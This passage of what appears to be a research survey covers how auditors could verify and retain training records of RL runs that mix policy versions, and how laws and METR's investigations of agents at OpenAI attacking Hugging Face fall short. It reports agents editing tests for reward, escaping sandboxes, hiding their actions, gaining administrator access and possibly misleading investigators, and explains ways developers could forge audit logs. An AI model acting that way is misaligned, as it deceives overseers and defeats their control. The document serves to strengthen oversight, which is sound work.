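| Repeating an optimizer step from its recorded batch | For that batch | If the edit affects the weights | For the new weights |
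| Recomputing a rollout from saved weights | No | If the edit no longer fits the weights | For that rollout, within a tolerance |

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

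h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ entry_t)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. A log of the example rollout might begin like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Input to the hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rollout 5: tokens and version spans | 0000 + entry 1 | a41c |
| 2 | Rollout 5 earns reward 1.0 | a41c + entry 2 | 7be0 |
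| 3 | Step 123 trains on rollout 5 | 7be0 + entry 3 | d95f |

If someone later changes the reward to 0, the hash of entry 2 changes, for example to 19f3. The hash of entry 3 covers that value, so it changes too, and the chain no longer ends in d95f. An auditor who wrote down d95f at the time can detect the edit without having seen any of the entries. This works only if the auditor has the earlier hash, because otherwise the developer can recompute every hash after the edit and present a consistent chain. The developer therefore has to send the latest hash to an outsider at short intervals.

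An auditor can't use the chain to detect an entry that the developer never wrote. To check for unlisted rollouts that were used in training, the auditor can repeat step 123 with only the listed rollouts. If the result matches version 123 bit for bit, an unlisted rollout almost certainly didn't contribute to it. Discarded rollouts don't affect the weights, so the auditor needs another way to detect them, such as consecutive numbers that the engine assigns when rollouts start. A gap in the numbers would show that a rollout is missing, but this check wouldn't detect rollouts from a second engine that kept no log.

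Text can also go missing inside a rollout. *RollVerify* (2026) describes a training loop that pauses unfinished rollouts at each update, cuts off any ending that fits the new policy poorly, and lets the new policy continue from what remains. (The "verification" in the name refers to this test of fit, not to a test of honesty.) If the log kept only the final text, it could be missing a plan to edit the tests even though every remaining token would pass a check.

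### What a replayed log certifies

In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) built a log of this kind for small neural networks learning two standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. The log has an entry for every action and every optimizer update. Each update entry includes hashes of the gradient and of the weights before and after the update. To check the log, a verifier recomputes the chain, repeats the recorded actions in the environment from the recorded seeds, and checks that the resulting states and rewards match the log exactly. All of the roughly 2.9 million replayed transitions matched.

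Liu also changed one reward in a copy of a log, and the verifier rejected the copy at that entry. This was an easy case because Liu left the later hashes unchanged, and a forger who controlled the log would recompute them.

According to Liu, these checks establish that the record is unchanged and that the environment can regenerate it. Liu states that they do not establish that the recorder was honest, and that they do not recover the weights over time, the optimizer's state, the gradients or the state of the random-number generator. The replay reuses the logged actions, so it can't show which policy chose them. The equivalent for a language model would be to rerun the recorded tool calls and compare the results. That could confirm that the test file changed, but not whether version 119 or 120 changed it.

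In an early version of the log, the hash of each update covered a bookkeeping field that had no effect on training, so two runs with identical updates got different hashes. Liu fixed this by hashing only the step number, the gradient, and the weights before and after the update. An auditor of a larger run could easily repeat the mistake by including clock times or machine names in the hash. Those fields are still evidence, though, so a developer could keep two hashes per entry, one over everything to detect edits and one over the core fields to compare runs.

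A well-protected record may still be of little use for recomputing rollouts. *FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in post-training a language model. The evidence bundle for these experiments includes a list of file hashes and a replay digest but deliberately leaves out checkpoints and weights. An outsider could confirm that the files are unchanged but couldn't recompute any rollouts from them.

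### Repeating parts of the training

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to show who had trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints, and a verifier repeats the training between some of them, prioritizing the intervals where the weights changed most. The verifier has to accept small differences because of hardware noise, and attackers soon exploited this. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes two of the attacks, in which a forger either chooses a "random" starting point close to the finished weights or constructs training data whose gradients lead there.

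Their own scheme, proof-of-training-data, makes the trainer fix the random seed and the order of the data. It also uses a cheap test based on memorisation. Right after training on a passage, a model predicts it unusually well compared with text it has never seen. The verifier measures

M = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on the passage)

at successive checkpoints, where loss is the model's prediction error, and checks that M jumps where the trainer says the passage was used. The checks can cost as little as 1.3% of the compute of the original run. However, the protocol doesn't apply when the data are not fully known before training, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes, and reinforcement learning is such a case. Nobody can fix the order of rollouts that the model has yet to write.

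In optimistic verifiable training, which Srivastava and colleagues proposed in 2024, the trainer's result stands unless an auditor repeats the training and gets a different one. If that happens, an arbiter settles the dispute. The training must be exactly repeatable, since otherwise an honest trainer and an honest auditor would get different results.

Newer schemes combine hash chains with exact repetition. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe one for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider chains a record of every step, saves the full training state at intervals, and seals the log. Only then does the auditor draw the steps to repeat, so the provider can't know in advance which ones it has to perform honestly. If k of N steps are false and the auditor repeats s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

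P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, P is 5% for a single false step and 41% for ten.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made every step of a pre-training run repeatable bit for bit on different hardware, from Nvidia GPUs to Apple computers, so that many volunteers can each check a few steps. The order of the training data depends only on a seed and the contents of the dataset. For reinforcement learning, a developer would have to supply the recorded batches instead, and the auditor would still need to check where the rollouts in them came from.

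### TOPLOC: checking rollouts from untrusted machines

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for checking that a particular model processed a particular text. The method uses the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model's last layer computes for each token. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, that list has 4,096 numbers and would take 8,192 bytes to store.

TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest values for every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. It treats each value and its position in the list as a point and computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. The proof stores the 128 coefficients at two bytes each, plus a two-byte number needed for the arithmetic, for a total of 258 bytes per 32 tokens. For the 24,000-token example rollout, the proof would take about 194 KB, compared with 197 MB for the full hidden states.

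The verifier feeds the logged text through the model, as in rescoring, and finds its own 128 largest values. It then compares them with the values from the proof, checking exponents and mantissas separately. A number's exponent sets its rough size, and its mantissa holds its digits. In BF16, the verifier rejects the proof if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the values with matching exponents differ by more than 10 units on average or 8 at the median.

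| Difference between generation and check | Differing exponents, out of 128 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 | All accepted |
| Software for the attention layers | At most 28 | All accepted |
| A short hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 | All rejected |
| Another model | At least 125 | All rejected |

The method's false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 0% in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing errors from the same experiments, so the rates could be higher for new models or hardware. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit generation. Versions 119 and 120 differ by only a slight gradient update, and Ong and colleagues warn that such updates are much harder to detect.

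*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an asynchronous training run that used TOPLOC for a 32-billion-weight model, with rollouts from volunteers' computers. Each volunteer's machine downloaded the weights, compared their hash with the trainer's, and generated rollouts for one numbered step. Creating the TOPLOC proofs slowed the machine by about 1%. Trusted validators then checked the proofs. They could check just a random sample because the volunteers didn't know which rollouts would be in it.

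A valid proof shows that the claimed weights processed the text, but not that they generated it. A volunteer could generate answers with a small model and then run them through the large one to make the proofs. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also checked the probabilities that the large model assigned to the tokens, since text from a smaller model contains too many improbable ones. They used each machine's address and the step number to determine its tasks, so that volunteers couldn't pick easy ones.

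This system lets the developer check the volunteers, but it would not stop the developer from deceiving an outside auditor. The developer could write a harmless transcript by hand, run it through version 120 and produce a valid proof. *DiFR* (2025) offers a way to prevent this. The verifier knows the random seed used for sampling and can predict almost every token, which leaves a forger very little choice of text. The method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

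*TensorCommitments* (2026) criticises fingerprints of the last layer alone and describes checks of selected layers that need neither a rerun of the model nor access to its full internal values. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, removes the tolerance. He found that, except with some programs for compressed weights, a verifier can reproduce the results of ordinary inference engines bit for bit if it knows the exact weights, the GPU type, the software, how the GPUs divided the work, and the batch size at each pass. He also wrote an emulator that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, so the verifier doesn't need the same hardware.

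### What mixed versions add

INTELLECT-2 gave each rollout a single step number. That isn't enough when the weights change during a rollout, because the checker then needs every policy version that contributed, the token positions where the versions switched, and a record of how the KV cache was handled at each switch. The following procedure is inferred from how the engines work.

If the engine cleared its cache at both updates in the example rollout, the checker runs the first 9,000 tokens through version 118, the first 17,000 through version 119 and all 24,000 through version 120. It compares only the tokens that each version sampled. The checker processes 50,000 tokens in total, about twice as many as for a single-version rollout of the same length. If the engine kept its cache, the checker has to rebuild the cache in order, but processes each token only once.

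A checker who wrongly assumes the caches were fresh could reject a correct record, because the effect of a stale cache can look like a wrong version label. In the Arctic-SWE experiments, caches ten updates old shifted the model's predictions by 0.00072 nats per token, while neighbouring versions may differ by 0.0001 or less.

Checking a rollout also requires that the policy version that generated it still exists. The servers that distributed weights in INTELLECT-2 kept only the last five checkpoints, so anyone checking a rollout later would depend on the trainer's own archive.

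Checks that allow small numerical differences probably can't tell neighbouring versions apart. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of the 16-bit weights were identical after eight training steps. A developer who labelled version 119's rollouts as version 120's would probably pass TOPLOC's test, which has to allow for differences between GPUs. Exact recomputation should expose the mistake. In a model with 32 billion weights, 320 million change even if only 1% do, and some of those changes would almost certainly alter the last digits of the hidden state.

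### Recovering a lost label from the text

Suppose the version label of a passage is missing, and an auditor wants to know whether version 119 or 120 wrote it. For each token, the auditor computes

log π₁₂₀(token) − log π₁₁₉(token)

and adds up the results. A positive total favours version 120. If version 120 did write the passage, the total grows on average by the KL divergence between the two versions at each token. At 0.0001 nats per token, the auditor needs about 46,000 tokens to reach 4.6 nats, which corresponds to odds of 100 to 1. At a tenth of that divergence, the figure is 460,000.

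The example rollout has only 8,000 tokens from version 119, which would yield 0.8 nats of evidence on average, or odds of about 2 to 1. The standard deviation is about 1.3 nats, so the total would favour the wrong version about a quarter of the time. The auditor could get more evidence by pooling passages that the engine sampled between the same two updates, if the log still shows which passages those were.

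Checking is harder for an outsider who has no access to the training records. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a statistical test that customers can use to compare a service's answers with samples from reference weights. The test detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4%, using an average of ten samples per prompt. But distortions such as heavy compression usually change a served model far more than one training step does, so consecutive policy versions would probably be harder to tell apart.

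Hardware noise also makes the check harder. Neighbouring versions may differ by only 0.00001 nats per token, and the Arctic-SWE developers found a mismatch about nine times that size with identical weights. Checking more tokens would average out independent errors, but not the consistent shift in probabilities that an engine may introduce by storing its weights in 8 bits.

The engine's recorded log-probabilities are much stronger evidence than the text, because they directly show the probability the sampler assigned to each token. If the noise were independent, normally distributed and of the size measured for Arctic-SWE, about nine tokens would be enough for odds of 100 to 1 at a divergence of 0.0001, and about 90 at 0.00001. Real errors are unlikely to be so regular, so the auditor should first try the method on passages whose version is certain. The method also assumes that nobody has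 falsified the log, since a forger could write down the probabilities that version 119 would have given.

### Cost, secrecy and attacks

Checking every record would take a large fraction of the compute used for the run. If the falsification is widespread, an outsider can detect it with less compute by checking a random sample. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 samples give a 96% chance of detection if 0.1% of the records are false, regardless of the total number of records. For the 32-billion-weight model, processing 3,200 rollouts like the example would take about seven H100-hours, plus the time to load nearly every saved version.

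Sampling is unlikely to catch a single falsified rollout. In a run with about a million rollouts, a sample of 3,200 would have a 0.3% chance of including it. Similarly, Donaghy and colleagues note that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. They propose checking every step, but their reproducible matrix operations are several times slower than ordinary ones.

An auditor can also check suspicious-looking entries first, but this is sometimes slower than random sampling. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by unusual changes in loss and weights. In two tests with false learning rates, audits that used this ranking took 49% and 67% less time than random sampling. For skipped updates, which looked normal in the records, they took 38% longer. In a reinforcement learning run, the auditor could check every rollout that a monitor flagged and a random sample of the rest.

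Developers may refuse to show outsiders their weights and rollouts. They can still hand over hashes during the run, because a hash reveals almost nothing about a long record, and who may inspect the contents can be decided later. With zero-knowledge proofs, a developer can also prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, but these proofs have been slow to produce. Ong and colleagues estimate that one earlier scheme would need about 23 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, the example rollout would take nine months. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 131 seconds for a model of that size, but its proof covers only how the final checkpoint performs on chosen texts, not the training that produced it.

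*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that comes closer to what an auditor of training needs. The software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update, repeats a few updates at random, and issues a certificate that doesn't disclose the training method. An outsider can use the certificate to check whether a given piece of data entered training. In reinforcement learning, this might show whether any step used the rollout with the edited tests. On a 2-billion-weight model, the software increased running time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. The fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machines and that the trainer must be unable to copy or modify.

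Attackers have broken earlier schemes, and they may break these too. The usual defense is to limit the audited party's choices by fixing seeds in advance and selecting the checks only after the log is sealed. A developer who can choose the sampling seed could repeat a task until the model behaves well, and log only that attempt. To prevent this, the seed could come from the task's number and a public random value, like the one Xia and colleagues propose for choosing which steps to check.

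In-flight updates would give the developer back some of that choice. Even with the same seed, switching weights at token 9,005 instead of 9,000 can change the text that follows, so a dishonest developer could try several switch points and keep the most harmless result. The auditor can limit this by comparing rollouts from the same engine. An update reaches all of an engine's unfinished rollouts at the same moment, so a developer who moved the switch in one would have to move it in the others and regenerate their text too.

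## What rules and proposals ask of developers

An outsider can check only the records a developer has kept. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers of advanced models to document their work and report serious incidents. None specifically requires a developer to keep training rollouts, save intermediate policy versions or record which version sampled each token. Researchers have proposed outside investigations and audits that would need such records, but the proposals do not specify what developers should keep or for how long.

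### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 53 of the AI Act (reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results and keep it up to date. On request, they must give it to a national authority or the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. An annex requires the documentation to also cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them. The article does not require the rollouts themselves, so a developer whose run mixes policy versions could probably comply by describing the scheme, for example that the engine loads new weights during rollouts and the trainer rejects data more than four versions old.

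Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have extra duties, and the Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 Code of Practice, sets out one way to meet these duties. Its drafters assumed that the duties would apply to 5 to 15 providers. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that companies following the Code comply with the Act. The duties took effect in August 2025. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones.

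The chapter's rules on serious incidents come closest to what an auditor of training would want. After a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. This report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. A root cause analysis, which can follow later, must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved, and the signatory must keep the information it gathered for at least five years.

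Signatories must provide this information only "to the best of their knowledge". If the developer deleted the rollouts before anyone noticed the incident, it can record that the information is missing. A recital warns that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, and that companies therefore need to document it beforehand. But the chapter doesn't list what to save during training.

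The chapter also uses "version" more broadly than a training auditor needs. Its glossary's examples include a model fine-tuned for another purpose and the same model with different tools or safeguards. Versions 118 and 120 of a policy, two optimizer steps apart, would hardly count as separate versions in that sense. A root cause analysis could therefore identify the model but not the weights that produced the output.

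In the report that accompanies a new model, the signatory includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, such as whole trajectories, from each relevant evaluation. It includes more if the AI Office asks. Five samples help a reader understand a test but give little information about how often a behavior occurs. If a model edits the tests in 10% of attempts, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will show it. The signatory also keeps descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for ten years after release. Neither the report nor these records have to include samples from training.

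It is unclear how far these rules apply to research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, yet the chapter's signatories commit to tracking serious incidents over a model's whole lifecycle. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never intended for production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

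### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such an incident could easily arise in training. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but this duty doesn't extend to rollouts because it applies to what the developer wrote about the model.

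New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law than the original version was. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the revenue threshold at $500 million a year, the deadline for incident reports at 72 hours, and the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*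 (2026).

According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, an incident report in New York has four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer's internal use of a model was involved. A developer can supply all four without any transcripts. The 72-hour deadline also doesn't preserve evidence if the run continues. A trainer that produces a version every ten minutes makes 432 of them in that time, and each one replaces the last unless the developer is already saving them.

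The first version of the RAISE Act, from 2025, had a stronger rule on records. It would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests for as long as the model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. A later bill on the New York State Senate's site repealed that article and replaced it. Even the earlier rule covered tests of a model, not the rollouts used to train it.

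Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the emphasis on transparency in all three states, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Training methods support this argument, since a rule written for synchronous training might have required one version number per batch, which would be useless for a rollout that mixes versions. But lawmakers could avoid this problem by stating the purpose of the record. For example, they could require developers to be able to identify the weights that produced any output in a reported incident, and let developers choose how to do it.

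### METR's call for root-cause investigations

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, wants much more than the laws require. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Investigators would describe what the agents did and examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

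METR wants outsiders to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and apply classifiers to the training data to count similar incidents. It also suggests ablations, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

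Classifying training data requires the rollouts, and counting incidents by version also requires their version labels. Ablations require more than these records because in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data. For example, suppose one rollout in a group of eight edits the tests and earns 1, while the other seven earn 0. If an investigator removes that rollout and repeats the optimizer step, the remaining seven all have an advantage of zero, so the group contributes nothing to the gradient. The investigator can easily do this for one step with the recorded batch and the saved training state. A few steps later, though, the recorded batches contain rollouts from versions that had learned from the edit, so the investigator has to generate new rollouts, which requires the original tasks, tools and reward code.

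METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) shows that several companies will give an outsider considerable access before any incident. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information. According to The Decoder, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes and attempts to hide what they had done. The report covers agents already in use inside the companies, so it is weaker evidence about training.

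80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how David Rein, a tester whom METR placed inside Anthropic, found cloud jobs that ran outside the company's monitoring. If rollouts ran in such jobs, a rule requiring a developer to archive everything its monitoring captures would not cover those rollouts. Rein also found that the models were very bad at some of the steps needed to cause serious damage.

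### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits by independent experts, similar to audits of company accounts. Auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, including model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates compute, and interviews with staff. The audits would cover whole companies, because a model can do harm without being released to the public.

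Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which is the peak of current practice, as the baseline for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It gives auditors more access and depends less on company statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels infeasible for now and call for research and pilot projects to change this.

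Version mixing is relevant to the difference between these levels. An auditor at the first level might accept a statement that no rollout in a run contained edited tests. To rule out deception about that statement, an auditor would need something like sealed logs, archived weights and exact recomputation of a random sample. This is an inference, but it suggests that the research agenda should include records as well as methods of checking them, because an auditor can't apply a better method later to a run whose records the developer has deleted.

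Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. They call for new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of settings that change quickly. For a training run, a finding about policy version 500 could be marked "valid while the reward code and task mix stay the same". The auditor would then need a dated log of changes to both.

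No proposal found for this survey specifies how long developers should keep rollouts, which checkpoints they should save or how they should label versions. The closest is OpenAI's September guideline that developers store transcripts from training in a form nobody can alter. As reported, it sets no retention period and doesn't mention version labels.

### A test of access at OpenAI

The day after METR published its proposal, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The table compares what METR had called for with what the researchers received.

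| METR's request | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run all models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the agents' message board |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Classify training data | No, because earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
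| Ablations | No |

The investigators couldn't resample the agents' decisions to join the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model afterward. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data from staff.

The agreement limited the work to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Six closely matched questions on METR's earlier list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. Three of METR's own topics fell outside the agreement: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. An investigator would need policy versions only for the last of these.

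OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations from the chain of thought to thirty and removed some context on how the research model was trained and used. METR could state whether important information was missing, and it reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the redactions noted in the text.

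The first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, was far from complete. When the investigators traced 15 messages about the attack, they found the writers of only three in this set. OpenAI repeated this with more messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, it used a simpler and broader search to supply about 1,200 transcripts, though the investigators already had some of them.

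An auditor who relies on a developer's selection of rollouts can miss most of the relevant activity, even if the developer is cooperating. The investigators found this gap by comparing the transcripts with the message board, but most training runs won't have an independent record like that.

The time allowed was also shorter than the minimum of 20 business days that the European Commission's chapter suggests for most evaluations of systemic risk, although an incident investigation is a different task. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. They took no payment but estimated that they used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

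METR wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts and answering questions during a busy period. The investigators also acknowledge that concern that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter objected that the analysis relied on a model that had taken part in the attack, and argued that the method would fail badly if models really were conspiring. Another commenter compared the investigation to an earlier inquiry at OpenAI, which the commenter considered closer to a cover-up. In reply, someone agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators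 return twice when their access proved insufficient. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's own report left out the prompt the company had given the agents.

The objection to using GPT-5.6 Sol is strong, and METR itself says it can't rule out that the model misled it. The evidence supports the suggestion of a cover-up less well, because OpenAI handed over much broader data once the gaps were known. But outsiders still have only OpenAI's account of how training contributed. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

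### The records each rule would need

The table shows what a developer with mixed-version rollouts would need to answer each demand fully. The middle column is an inference, because none of these rules or proposals appears to address version mixing.

| Rule or proposal | Records needed | Must the developer keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Description of the update scheme, staleness limits and reward | Yes, as a document |
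| EU Code, samples from evaluations | Evaluation transcripts and the checkpoint tested | Five random samples per evaluation, more on request |
| EU Code, root cause analysis | Rollouts with tool results, version spans and the weights behind them | Five years for what it gathers; no list of what to gather |
| SB 53 and RAISE, incident reports | Date and short account of the incident | No rule on rollouts or weights |
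| METR's investigations | All rollouts, including discarded ones; version labels; saved weights; batch lists; full training state | Not specified |
| Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Training settings and change logs; at the highest level, sealed records that an auditor can recompute | Not specified |

### What retention would cost

Storage is the easiest cost to estimate. In the earlier example, with 250 billion weights and 2,000 versions, storing compressed differences between versions plus a full copy every 100 versions takes about 26 TB. Saving the full training state every 100 steps would add about 60 TB, at 12 bytes per weight. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, five years of storage would cost about $31,000 for the versions alone and $103,000 with the training state. Full copies of every version would cost $1.2 million. Large tool results and copies of environments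 would add to these costs, and a big developer has many runs. Even so, the two cheaper archives cost far less than the credits METR used in six days.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Rollouts reveal a developer's tasks and reward design, and a competitor could train its own model on the chains of thought. Companies already withhold less sensitive information than this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it made no redactions. The reviewers expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

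But secrecy justifies restricting access to the records, not deleting them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors inspect sensitive material on company premises under strict confidentiality agreements, and having AI systems summarise what the company can't share directly. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, could receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one.

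Rollouts can also contain personal data, for instance if the tasks come from real conversations or the agent reads web pages. In the July attack, agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to their message board. The EU Code's retention periods are subject to other EU law, including rules on how long companies may keep personal data.

Removing such data from a rollout damages it as evidence. If a developer replaces an email address with a placeholder, every later token follows a different context from the one the model saw, and rescoring no longer gives the original probabilities. A developer could keep the exact tokens encrypted and let most staff work from a redacted copy. It could also build the hash chain from fingerprints of the entries, each computed with a secret random number, instead of from the entries themselves. Auditors could then still check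 the rest of the chain after the developer deletes an entry's contents to comply with the law.

Stored weights create the greatest danger, because stealing one complete version is enough to obtain a powerful model. Intermediate versions may be especially dangerous, since some have not yet had safety training. A model itself could also steal weights. The EU chapter lists a model copying its own weights among the threats, and agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to parts of the company's infrastructure.

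Archiving only the differences reduces this risk somewhat, because they are of little use without a full copy to apply them to. The developer can keep the full copies encrypted, away from the training machines, and hold the keys elsewhere. The EU chapter already calls for signatories to encrypt unreleased weights and keep a register of every device and location that holds them. Adding the version number and checksum to that register would make it useful for attribution too. OpenAI's treatment of its research model shows the drawback of very strict protection, which preserves the evidence but prevents investigators from running it.

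All four costs depend on how long the developer keeps complete records. That period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a problem. Agents began leaving one another notes in May, and more than two months passed before OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A 60-day limit would have destroyed the earliest records of those notes. A developer could keep complete records for six months or a year, then keep only the flagged rollouts, a random sample of whole groups from the rest, and the policy versions that produced them. It would suspend deletion during any open investigation.
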